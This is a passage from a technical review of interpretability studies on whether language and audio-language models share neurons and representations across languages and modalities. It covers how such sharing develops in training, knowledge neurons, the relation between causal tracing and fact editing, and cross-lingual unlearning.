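g = z · ∂y/∂z,

where z is the neuron's value on the image and y is the model's score for a noun in the caption. A neuron scores highly if it has a large value and the noun's score depends strongly on it. The researchers then applied the unembedding to the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 14 was active on the parts of images that showed horses, and its vector promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Disabling up to 6,400 random neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, hardly affected the noun's probability. Disabling the same number of top-scoring neurons reduced it by 80 per cent on average.

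The ablation confirms that the scores identify neurons that affect the caption. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the researchers had selected the neurons for their effect on the same noun. They measured the neurons' responses to images and effects on words, but not whether the horse neuron also responds when GPT-J reads about horses. Still, GPT-J had learned from text alone, so these neurons must have developed for text and were later reused for images.

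### Neurons shared by sound and text

In October 2026, Lin, Yang and colleagues compared neurons on audio and text input in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They tested three audio-language models on animal sounds, a speaker's emotion and gender, and the language spoken. These four tasks have 24 possible answers, or labels, such as "dog" or "angry". For each label, the models processed recordings and, separately, five short English descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry".

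Lin and colleagues scored every neuron by how much more active it was for one label than for the others:

s(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over all other labels c′ in the task,

where μ(c) is the neuron's average activation for label c. Like the localizer for grammatical agreement, this measure leaves out units that are equally active on everything. The researchers listed the 100 or 200 highest-scoring neurons for the recordings and did the same for the descriptions. Neurons on both lists are their cross-modal concept neurons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two lists for the same animal had roughly 80 of 200 neurons in common, against about 35 for two different animals and less than one by chance. Matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones in all three models. This was statistically significant for every task except gender, which has too few labels for the test.

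Lin and colleagues also criticise the use of cosine similarity as evidence for a hub. When they compared all the neurons at once, 88 to 100 per cent of the variation in cosine similarity came from some labels being similar to everything. Whether the labels matched explained less than 2 per cent for emotion, gender and language, and at most 10 per cent for animals. This is a good reason not to trust raw similarities. The problem affects Wu and colleagues' work less, because they subtracted the average for mismatched pairs and compared hidden states rather than neurons, but the result suggests that the differences they found could leave out most of what the model shares.

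Lin and colleagues used steering to test whether the shared neurons can change what a model reports hearing. They took the difference between the activations for two descriptions, such as "happy" and "sad", and added it only to the shared neurons for "happy" while the model listened to a sad voice. They counted how often the model answered "happy". They ran 72 tests, one for each of 24 labels in each of the three models. Steering the shared neurons worked significantly better than steering random sets of the same size in 42 tests: 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3, but only seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

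With strong enough steering, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled every silent recording "happy", compared with 20 per cent without steering and at most 45 per cent when random neurons were steered. Silence contains no emotion to recognise, so the steering vector must have supplied the answer by itself, as a word in the prompt might have done. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses these neurons when it recognises a happy voice.

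Lin and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting growing numbers of a task's shared neurons to zero and recording when accuracy had fallen by more than 10 per cent and stayed down. If the neurons are specific to the task, its accuracy should fall before accuracy on the other three tasks does. Each cell gives the number of disabled neurons at which the task began to fail, followed by the number at which the others did.

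| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 10,336 / 26,763 | 5,862 / 180,203 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |

The task itself failed first in ten of the twelve cases, although the result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 isn't reliable because it held in only 39 per cent of repeated samples of the test recordings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's about 530,000 neurons were enough to impair each task.

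Lin and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to a label's meaning or only to the word for it. They replaced "angry" with "furious" and the other emotion labels with synonyms, and found largely the same neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. Disabling the neurons found with the synonyms lowered accuracy on emotions by 8 to 16 per cent, depending on the number disabled, compared with 9 to 19 per cent for those found with the original labels and 2 to 4 per cent for random neurons. But accuracy on the other tasks also fell by 4 to 7 per cent, so the neurons aren't used only for emotions.

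These neurons fit the definition of a hub unit better than most of the neurons in the multilingual studies, because Lin and colleagues tested both their selectivity and their effect. But random neurons are again too weak a control. In a harder comparison, disabling the neurons that respond most specifically to the recordings did about as much damage. The shared neurons are therefore important for recognising sounds, but not clearly more important than neurons that respond mainly to sound. All the descriptions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether the same neurons would respond to "angry" in French or Chinese.

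All three models started from text models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, started from the same one, so their similar results are not fully independent. DeSTA2.5-Audio kept its text model unchanged and only learned to convert audio into a form that model could use. If starting from a text model were enough to produce shared neurons, the effects should be at least as strong in DeSTA2.5-Audio as in the other two, but they were weaker. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech, which can reveal the spoken language without the audio. The transcripts can't explain the result for animal sounds, because they were empty for 94 per cent of those recordings. DeSTA2.5-Audio's text model also comes from a different family, and three models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

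## How sharing develops during training

Audio-language models may share neurons between sound and text because they began as text models, but researchers can seldom work out a model's history from the finished model alone. They can't tell whether languages shared representations from the start or came to share them later, or whether the sharing depended on English. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint to see which changes came first. This can rule out a proposed cause that appeared after its supposed effect, though two things that change together may still have separate causes. Researchers who train their own models can also change one ingredient, such as the proportion of English text, while keeping the rest the same.

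### Concept neurons that come to coincide

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank followed three models through training. Two were BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The third had about 257 million parameters, and they trained it themselves on equal amounts of text in 16 languages. The results for the smaller BLOOM model are the most detailed, but the other two showed the same trends.

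They first trained a simple classifier to identify a text's language from one hidden state at a random position. After 1,000 training steps of the language model, the classifier did well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57 per cent in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and recovered over the last ten layers. Single states in the middle of the model therefore held less information about the text's language than they had earlier in training. Some information probably remained, since Martins and Dunn could identify the language of whole sentences almost perfectly from the middle layers of another model.

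To find neurons for concepts, Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected English sentences with and without each one. They used a translation model to translate the sentences into the other languages. For each concept in each language, they ranked all feed-forward neurons by average precision and listed the best 500. Early in training, the lists for two languages had little in common. The overlap grew until about step 100,000 and barely changed afterwards. By the end, two languages shared an average of 83 neurons, about a sixth of each list. The model has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two unrelated lists would share only two or three by chance.

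The paper doesn't compare lists for different concepts, such as "earthquake" in Spanish and "joy" in Chinese, so very active neurons may account for part of the overlap. The sentences in each language were also translations of the same set. A neuron that responds to dates could appear in every language's list for "earthquake" if those sentences happened to contain many dates. But the sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so their shared content can't easily explain why the overlap grew.

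The shared neurons were mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The first layers also had many concept neurons, but languages shared few of them, probably because these neurons recognised particular words. Languages with the same script tended to have more similar neurons, which could be due to shared tokens. But shared tokens can't explain why neurons were also very similar across Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related languages of southern India that each have their own script.

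Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how the neurons affect the text the model writes. They took the 500 neurons for a concept in one language, fixed them at their typical values on sentences about that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. With neurons found using Spanish text, the model wrote mostly in Spanish at step 10,000. At step 400,000 it wrote mostly in English, including a report about strong earthquakes in Japan. With neurons found using Swahili text, it didn't write much Swahili at any checkpoint.

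The switch to English suggests that the neurons had stopped representing Spanish in particular, but it is weaker evidence that they had come to represent the concept. The researchers counted the languages of 20,000 texts per checkpoint but gave only examples of texts that fit the concept, and one of the texts for "joy" just praises some photographs. A stricter test would start the text in French or Hindi and check whether the earthquake neurons still make the model write about earthquakes.

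### Limited capacity as an explanation

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute these changes to compression. Early in training, the model has enough capacity to store "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately. As it learns more, it has less capacity to spare and starts to use one representation for all three, which takes up less space. For the same reason, an autoencoder is less likely to learn a separate feature for each concept in each language. Their explanation draws on a theory by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby that neural networks first fit their data and then discard unnecessary details.

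The order of events fits this account but also fits others. A model might need more training to learn what an earthquake is than to learn which words are Spanish, and its representations of earthquakes would then converge late even if it had ample capacity. To test the role of capacity, one would train models of different sizes on the same text and compare how much each model shares across languages. The two BLOOM models differ greatly in size, but Riemenschneider and Frank warn that the results for their three models aren't directly comparable, partly because the checkpoints come at different intervals.

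### Patching at 26 checkpoints

A neuron can rank high for a concept without affecting how the model translates it. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore repeated the patching experiment of Dumas and colleagues at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. For example, while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they patch in averaged states for "mill" from other languages, which should make it answer "moulin" ("mill") instead.

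The main tests used 256 pairs of nouns, with answers in English, Russian or Chinese. The averages excluded English and both languages of the prompt they were inserted into. This largely fixes a weakness of the original experiment, where one of the five averaged words was already in the language of the answer. For Chinese answers the problem partly remains, because the averages still included Cantonese, which shares many written characters with Mandarin. Körner and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

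Even at early checkpoints, the patched model gave the right word at least about as often as when it translated normally, for most language pairs. When the answer was in English, states from an English prompt worked best at first, but the averaged states were close behind. For Chinese and Russian answers, the English states were no better than the averaged states and sometimes worse. The English states should have had a large early advantage if the model had first built its concepts in English and attached other languages later. Körner and colleagues conclude that separate concept spaces don't form long before a shared one.

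The apparent conflict with BLOOM's late convergence may arise because the two studies looked at different stages of training. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, or 1.2 per cent of its training, and a stage with separate representations could have ended by then. The studies also measured different things. Inputs in two languages can produce the same hidden state through different neurons, so patching might work before the lists of neurons match.

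Results from two other models are inconclusive. In OLMo 2 7B, whose first checkpoint comes after only a billion tokens, patching became more successful during training. But its training text is English with some other languages included by accident, so the slow improvement may only reflect how little text there was in those languages. Patching already worked at the first public checkpoint of Apertus 8B, but that model had processed 210 billion tokens by then.

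### Differences between languages and false gains

EuroLLM's normal translations were better for languages with more training text. English made up half of the text for most of training, Spanish and French around 6 per cent each, and Estonian and Finnish around 1 per cent each. Under patching, the input language mattered much less, as expected when the patch replaces the word to be translated, but the output language still mattered. English answers improved the most over normal translation, followed by Chinese and then Russian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model is better at turning shared concepts into words in some languages than in others.

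For the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers switched from parallel text that mostly paired English with one other language to text aligned across many languages. Normal translation improved at this point, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The new parallel text is a plausible cause, but the developers also increased the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34 per cent, and comparing checkpoints can't separate the effects of the two changes.

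Some of the gains from patching came from resolving ambiguous words and avoiding copied ones, rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model could answer "avocado", while the patched one gave the expected answer, "attorney". In most other languages the word for a lawyer doesn't also mean a fruit, so averaging across languages removed the ambiguity. The unpatched model also tended to copy words that exist in both languages, leaving French "tour" as "tour" instead of "tower". Patching made this mistake less likely because the averaged state contained no French word to copy. Both cases are examples of the majority vote that Dumas and colleagues described. They show that later layers can use a combination of languages, but not that the average represents a concept better than the model's own state does.

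Native speakers also sorted the patched model's mistakes and found more near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than unrelated words. So the averaged states contained part of the meaning even when the model didn't produce the right word. For the rarest French and Spanish words, however, patching caused more mistakes than it prevented.

### Training without English

English was the largest language in EuroLLM's training data throughout, so its checkpoints can't show whether a shared stage needs English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues varied the share of English. They trained four GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained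 a fifth model on equal parts of those four languages, without English.

For each feature of a transcoder, Harrasse and colleagues took the 100 text sequences that activated it most and calculated the entropy of their languages. They scaled the result from 0, for a feature whose sequences were all in one language, to 1, for a feature whose sequences were split equally among all five. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. In every 12-layer model, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The model without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

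Middle layers can therefore develop many features that serve several languages without English in the training data. It is less certain that those features represent meaning, because a feature for commas would also score close to 1. Attribution graphs provide better evidence. When the models completed the sentence "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in different languages, the middle of each graph contained groups of features that respond to several languages. But these graphs come only from the models whose training data included English, so for the model without English, the conclusion depends on the entropy curve.

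Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared stage a property of the architecture. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they compared models trained on different mixtures of text, not models with different architectures. The closest they came to testing architecture was a set of four-layer models trained on simple stories, in which sharing did not peak in the middle layers.

The mix of languages in the training data affected which concepts a model could use in a given language. The model trained on 90 per cent English failed the Arabic prompt about the opposite of "men". Its graph for that prompt lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. When the experimenters added these features, the model gave the right answer. Models trained on 50 per cent English or less had these features in Arabic.

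Even with equal amounts of training data in all five languages, the models did best in English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenisation. Although the tokeniser was also trained on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into more pieces than English ones (1.97 against 1.53 on average), and the Arabic pieces were less likely to match meaningful parts of the word. The first layers then had to put the words back together before processing them further. A language can therefore reach the shared stage with worse input than another language.

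One set of figures that Harrasse and colleagues report can't be right as defined. They count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if each accounted for exactly half of its sequences, which can't be true of most features. Yet they report that 77 per cent of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English when English makes up 20 per cent of the text, and 84 per cent when it makes up 90 per cent. They infer that more English makes the other languages converge on it.

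The model without English shows that sharing can develop without it, but English may still have a special role in models where it dominates the training data. One possible explanation for the logit lens results for Llama 2 and the direct connections from shared features to English words in Claude 3.5 Haiku is that English is the easiest output for a shared stage that would have formed anyway.

### Models that each learned one language

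All these models learned several languages with one set of parameters. If sharing comes from what the languages describe, models that each know only one language should also come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on one representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from very different data. The name refers to Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows of a deeper reality. Text and photographs would be two kinds of shadow. If the hypothesis is right, a language model should represent two captions similarly when a vision model represents the matching photographs similarly.

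In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea across languages. Their main models, from the Goldfish family, each learned from up to a gigabyte of text in one language. The models had the same architecture but separate vocabularies and parameters, and English made up at most 0.1 per cent of the non-English models' training text.

Cosine similarity between the states of two such models is meaningless, because nothing makes the first number in one correspond to the first number in the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared how each model arranges the same sentences. For each model, one can subtract the average state and make a table of the products between the states of every two sentences. If K and L are the tables for the two models, their similarity is

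CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

which is the cosine between the tables. Rotating all the states of one model leaves its table unchanged. On a standard set of translated sentences, the average over 36 language pairs was 0.78 in the last layer, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. English and German scored 0.82, Chinese and Arabic 0.64. The scores rose with the amount of training text. Five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups, averaged 0.71 against 0.18.

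Part of the difference could come from shared length or topic, but the next two experiments are more demanding. Zhou and colleagues looked for the rotation W that brings the states X of one model closest to the states Y of the other, minimising

‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I.

The rotation W was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs. For new sentences, the nearest state after rotation belonged to the correct translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. A mapping that could also stretch the space was correct 81.4 per cent of the time.

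They then used the same rotation to patch one model's states into another. They gave the English model a sentence about one country's capital and the German model a sentence about another's, then replaced the German state for the second country with the rotated English state for the first. This made the first country's capital more probable in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for states from the German model itself and about half for random states with similar statistics. Rotated states also did better than chance in French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese.

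Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure only requires the other capital to become more probable, and it might still be an unlikely answer. For each language, they also chose the layer where patching began based on where the rotation worked well. With a fixed layer, the rotated states still did better than random ones on seven kinds of fact between English and German, and the difference was clear on four of them.

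Separate models can thus arrange meanings in similar ways, but they can use each other's states only after an experimenter has fitted a rotation. A single model whose representations of different languages matched only after such a rotation would lack a semantic hub. The study explains why languages might share an arrangement of meanings, but not why one model would put equivalent meanings in the same place.

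### A grammar with shared upper rules

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, address both questions with artificial languages. Each sentence begins as one abstract symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols that are more specific, further rules replace each of those with two more, and so on until only words are left. Two languages share the upper rules but not the lower ones. For example, shared rules might turn an event into an animal and an action, after which English rules turn the animal into "the cat" and French rules turn it into "le chat". Two sentences are translations of each other if they have the same upper symbols. The distance between two languages increases with the number of levels at which their rules differ.

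Belief propagation, a known algorithm, predicts the next word in such a language as well as possible. It works upwards from the words read so far, calculating how probable each symbol is at each level in turn, then works back down towards the next word. With four levels, as in the main experiments, this takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues assume that each layer of a network carries out one step and keeps any earlier results that later steps need. They compared the resulting predictions for every layer with transformers trained on the same sentences.

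Several observations about real models follow from this. The first and last layers process words and other symbols specific to one language, while the middle layers process shared symbols, so representations of translations are most alike in the middle layers. They are never identical there, because the network must retain information about the language to choose the next word. Closer languages share more levels, so their middle-layer representations have more in common. A network trained on too little text learns only the lower rules. If it never learns the shared ones, its representations of translations don't become similar at all, as one might expect for languages with little text.

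Two transformers trained separately on one language each also became similar in their middle layers. This doesn't exactly match the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose CKA scores were nearly the same in all layers instead of peaking in the middle. The difference may come from the measure. Doshi and colleagues prefer to compare which sentences are nearest neighbours, citing work that found CKA to be weak support for the platonic hypothesis. In the monolingual models, the rotation did work best in the middle layers.

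The theory also distinguishes similarity from what Doshi and colleagues call alignment. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (2, 0, 0, 0), "dog" as (0, 2, 0, 0), "chat" as (0, 0, 2, 0) and "chien" as (0, 0, 0, 2). The representations of the two animals are equally far apart in both languages. But a later layer that distinguishes cats from dogs by subtracting the second number from the first would get 2 and −2 in English, and 0 for both animals in French. The two languages' representations are arranged similarly but not aligned, so the languages don't share a hub.

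In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, shared rules alone led to similarity without alignment. Alignment also required mixing the languages within sentences, by replacing each phrase with its translation with probability ε. To test for alignment, they trained a classifier to recognise shared symbols in one language and tested it on the other. The classifier failed if the transformer had trained without mixed sentences, however much text it had seen. With mixed sentences, the number of training sentences needed for alignment was roughly proportional to 1/ε. If 10,000 sentences are enough when 10 per cent of phrases are replaced, the transformer should need about 100,000 at 1 per cent.

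The theory makes a new prediction about real models. Because middle layers contain old, language-specific results alongside newly computed abstract ones, removing whatever can be predicted from the previous layer should leave a part that is more similar across languages. Doshi and colleagues found this in most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, using English sentences and their Romanian and Polish translations.

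Real languages don't divide as neatly as the artificial ones. In the artificial languages, the upper rules also fix the order of the parts, so translations always have their phrases in the same order. Japanese, however, puts the verb at the end, and English usually doesn't. Real languages also differ in their abstract distinctions. Some, for example, have separate words for "we" depending on whether it includes the listener. The theory assumes that meaning is shared at the top of the hierarchy and explains what follows from that.

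### Capacity, shared structure and mixed text

Results from the monolingual models make shared structure the best explanation for why languages have similar arrangements. Each Goldfish model learned one language with its own vocabulary, so neither competition for space in the model nor shared tokens can explain the similarity. It is less clear whether the structure comes from the world or from the text. Cats and dogs are alike everywhere, but newspapers everywhere also report on elections in much the same way. Among the 36 language pairs, similar syntax was the best single predictor of similar representations (syntactic distance and CKA had a correlation of −0.64), so the form of the text seems to matter as well as its subject. Models of the artificial languages also converged, even though those languages aren't about anything, so common patterns in the text are enough for convergence, whatever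 produces those patterns.

Something else has to align those arrangements along the same directions within one model. Mixed-language text did this for the artificial languages, and bilingual web pages, quotations and loanwords in ordinary training text offer similar help. EuroLLM also had parallel text throughout its training. Names and numbers that look the same in two languages could also help, but the artificial languages had no words in common, so they don't show how much.

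Limited capacity could also push a model to share representations across languages, but the evidence is mixed. Riemenschneider and Frank cite Dufter and Schütze's 2020 observation that too many parameters may make a model less multilingual, as the compression account predicts. But Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Larger models usually also learn from more text, which could outweigh the effect of their extra capacity.

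The languages' failure to align without mixed sentences doesn't rule out limited capacity as a cause of alignment either. The transformers in that experiment had hidden states of 512 numbers and only 16 symbols per level in each language, so they had ample room to represent the languages separately. Training much narrower models on the same sentences, still without mixing, would show whether limited capacity is enough to align the languages.

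## What a hub shows about where concepts are stored

A model can produce the same hidden state for a concept in two languages while using different weights for each. Finding hidden states that languages share therefore doesn't settle whether the model stores "Berlin is the capital of Germany" once or separately for every language.

### Four meanings of "where"

"Where a model stores a fact" can mean where one can read the fact from a hidden state, where changing a hidden state changes the answer, which weights produce the answer, or which weights one has to change to alter or remove the fact. These locations can differ, as an invented model shows.

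The model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "La capitale della Germania è" with "Berlino". In both runs, the state after layer 10 has a value of 6 along the direction for the concept BERLIN, and the last layers convert any value above 2 into the word for Berlin in the prompt's language. In English, one neuron in layer 5 and another in layer 8 each contribute 3 to this value. In Italian, two different neurons, in layers 6 and 9, each contribute 3.

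This model has a perfect semantic hub. A classifier can read BERLIN from the state after layer 10 in either language, and replacing that state with one from a question about France changes the answer in both. Yet the two languages use different neurons to produce the fact. Disabling one of the two English neurons doesn't change the answer, because the other is enough to produce it. Disabling both removes the fact in English but not in Italian.

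Altering the fact is easier than removing it. A new neuron in layer 12 that detects questions about Germany's capital could add 10 in the direction for BONN, and the model would then answer "Bonn" in both languages, even though nothing in layer 12 had produced the original answer. An edit that carries over to another language is therefore weak evidence that both languages use the same stored fact, since the edit may act after the two languages' routes have met. Erasing the weights that produced the English answer is a better test. If the model then loses the fact in Italian too but keeps unrelated facts, both languages depended on those weights.

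### Neurons for facts

Most searches for shared storage look for knowledge neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that a model needs in order to state a particular fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for ones that English and Chinese have in common. They scored each neuron by

Attr = (w − w′) ∫₀¹ P′(w′ + α(w − w′)) dα,

where w is the neuron's activation on the question, w′ is a baseline activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with the activation. If nothing else varies, the integral simply adds up to P(w) − P(w′). Suppose "Dodoma" has a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Tanzania, and 0.2 when the neuron is at its baseline. The neuron then scores 0.5. A high score shows that the neuron's activation affects the answer, but the neuron might make any African capital more likely rather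 than store this fact.

Chen and colleagues studied mGPT and mBERT, an older multilingual model that fills in missing words. For each fact, they listed the neurons in each language that scored above a set fraction of that language's highest score, and called the neurons on both lists language-independent. To test these neurons, they suppressed or strengthened them and divided the average change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact. The table gives the sum of the two ratios, one for suppressing and one for strengthening. If the edits affected unrelated facts as much as the intended ones, the sum would be 2.

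| Facts | Neurons changed | mBERT | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Common to both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 |
| English | One language's, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| English | Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Chinese | Common to both languages | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Chinese | One language's, tested in the other | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Chinese | Each language's in turn | 4.09 | 3.65 |

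The common neurons work well for Chinese facts, but for English facts they barely distinguish the intended fact from an unrelated one. In Chinese, editing each language's neurons in turn did worse than editing the common neurons, but in English it did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that multiple edits may confuse the model, which would explain only the Chinese result.

Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons that can stand in for each other, like the English neurons in layers 5 and 8 of the invented model. Suppressing either one hardly lowers the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowers it sharply. They call these degenerate neurons, after a term in biology for different parts that can do the same job. They distinguish this from redundancy because each neuron may also be used for facts that its partner isn't, so deleting it could impair the model's recall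 of those facts. Such pairs also occur in the monolingual BERT and GPT-2, so they are not simply one copy of the fact per language. A neuron may therefore help store a fact even if ablating it alone changes nothing. The search covered only pairs, to keep the number of combinations manageable, so it would have missed larger groups.

A neuron's score can also depend on how one words the question. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, therefore collected several wordings of 7,849 facts in seven languages, including Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. For each neuron, they combined the scores from different wordings into

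s = α₁ · mean − α₂ · standard deviation,

and then did the same across languages. With both constants set to 1, a neuron that scores 0.5 on each of three wordings gets 0.5, while one that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 gets only 0.13. Varying the wording mattered more than the way they combined the languages. In Llama 3 8B, using one wording per fact weakened the selected neurons' effect on the answers by 15.5 per cent. Intersecting the languages' lists, as in the earlier study, weakened it by 7.5 per cent.

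Cao and colleagues then set the weights of the selected neurons to zero, a test that could reveal common storage. In Llama 3, this erased 68 per cent of the facts on average, ranging from 62 per cent in Chinese to 81 per cent in Finnish. Zeroing the same number of random neurons erased 41 per cent. But only 10 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, compared with 7 per cent for random neurons. They explain that good results in many languages require editing a relatively large number of neurons. The erasure of facts in all seven languages is weak evidence that the model stores a given fact in the same place for each language, because the edit also changed most of the model's other answers.

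Both studies found many of the shared neurons in the last layers, although hidden states are usually most alike across languages in the middle layers. The scoring method may explain this, because it counts any effect on the answer, and neurons near the output affect the answer most directly.

### Which steps of recall languages share

A fact doesn't have to be stored in one place. Earlier work on English models divided recall into three steps. The model first enriches its representation of the subject, so that the state for "France" includes facts about France. The last token then takes in the relation, such as "capital of", and information about the subject. Finally, the model extracts the answer. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied which of these steps depend on the language, using XGLM, EuroLLM 9B and mT5, which has a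 separate encoder and decoder.

Researchers took the hidden state at the last token of an English question and patched it into a question in another language. In one experiment, they patched the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When they did this at the middle layers of XGLM or EuroLLM, the model often named the capital in Spanish, "París". The copied state contained the relation but not yet the output language.

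In another experiment, the English question was about the capital of France and the Spanish one about the capital of Germany. Patching somewhat later layers often produced the English "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín". At those layers, the state already specified the relation and the answer language, but the model still took the subject from the Spanish prompt. An instruction formed in English could therefore work on a subject representation formed in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, while extraction is language-specific.

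In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same depth, so the experiment couldn't separate them. In the other two models, the relation arrived first. Dumas and colleagues found the opposite order in translation, perhaps because a translation prompt mainly specifies the output language.

The components that extract the answer also differ between languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, feed-forward layers extract it for most languages, but attention does most of the extraction for English. Two languages can therefore share a representation of France but use different weights to extract "Paris" from it.

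These experiments have two limits as evidence about storage. The patched states always came from English, so they don't show whether an instruction formed in Turkish works on a Russian subject. Fierro and colleagues also used only facts that the model recalled correctly. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 of them in English, 1,913 in Spanish and 308 in Korean, and they left out Japanese because the model recalled only 42. The results describe how recall works when it succeeds but don't explain why it fails much more often in some languages.

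### Locating a fact and editing it

It seems obvious that the best place to edit a fact is the place where one has located it. The usual way of locating facts is causal tracing. An experimenter adds random noise to the subject of a question, which makes the model forget the answer, then restores the original hidden state at one position and layer. The tracing effect is

P(answer | noisy subject, restored state) − P(answer | noisy subject).

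In one example, adding noise to the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.6, the effect of restoring that state would be 0.599.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing on 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. The edits were made in nine layers with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

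One objection is that ROME leaves little variation for tracing to explain, because its average success was above 96 per cent in every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues partly answer this with experiments on three more editing methods and several other goals, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy subject as the tracing.

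Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the output of earlier ones, so an edit in one layer can override information from others, as the new neuron in layer 12 did. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since it shows which hidden states carry the fact during a run, not where to edit the weights. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

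The result weakens a common argument in the multilingual studies, which is that a successful edit of the selected neurons confirms that those neurons stored the fact. An edit elsewhere may work just as well. The argument would be stronger if the studies showed that editing the selected neurons works better than making equally large edits elsewhere.

### Forgetting a fact in several languages

Unlearning methods try to remove facts from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether removing facts in one language also removes them in others. They translated TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also made versions of the Hindi and Chinese texts in Latin letters.

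The comparison covered seven methods, including Lizzo and Heck's own, UNLEARN. It searches for a small set of directions in the weights that encode the facts, separates them from directions needed for other tasks, and removes them. The table shows its forgetting scores in Llama 3. A score above 0.1 counts as success.

| Removed in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
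| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | <0.001 | 0.035 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Forgetting carried over easily among English, Spanish and Italian. It carried over from English to Hindi only when the Hindi was in Latin letters, and hardly at all from Hindi in Devanagari to the European languages. The Hindi sentences are the same in both scripts, so the difference must come from how the model reads or writes each script. In the newer Llama 4, removal in English narrowly failed to carry over to Hindi in either script, with scores of 0.085 and 0.095.

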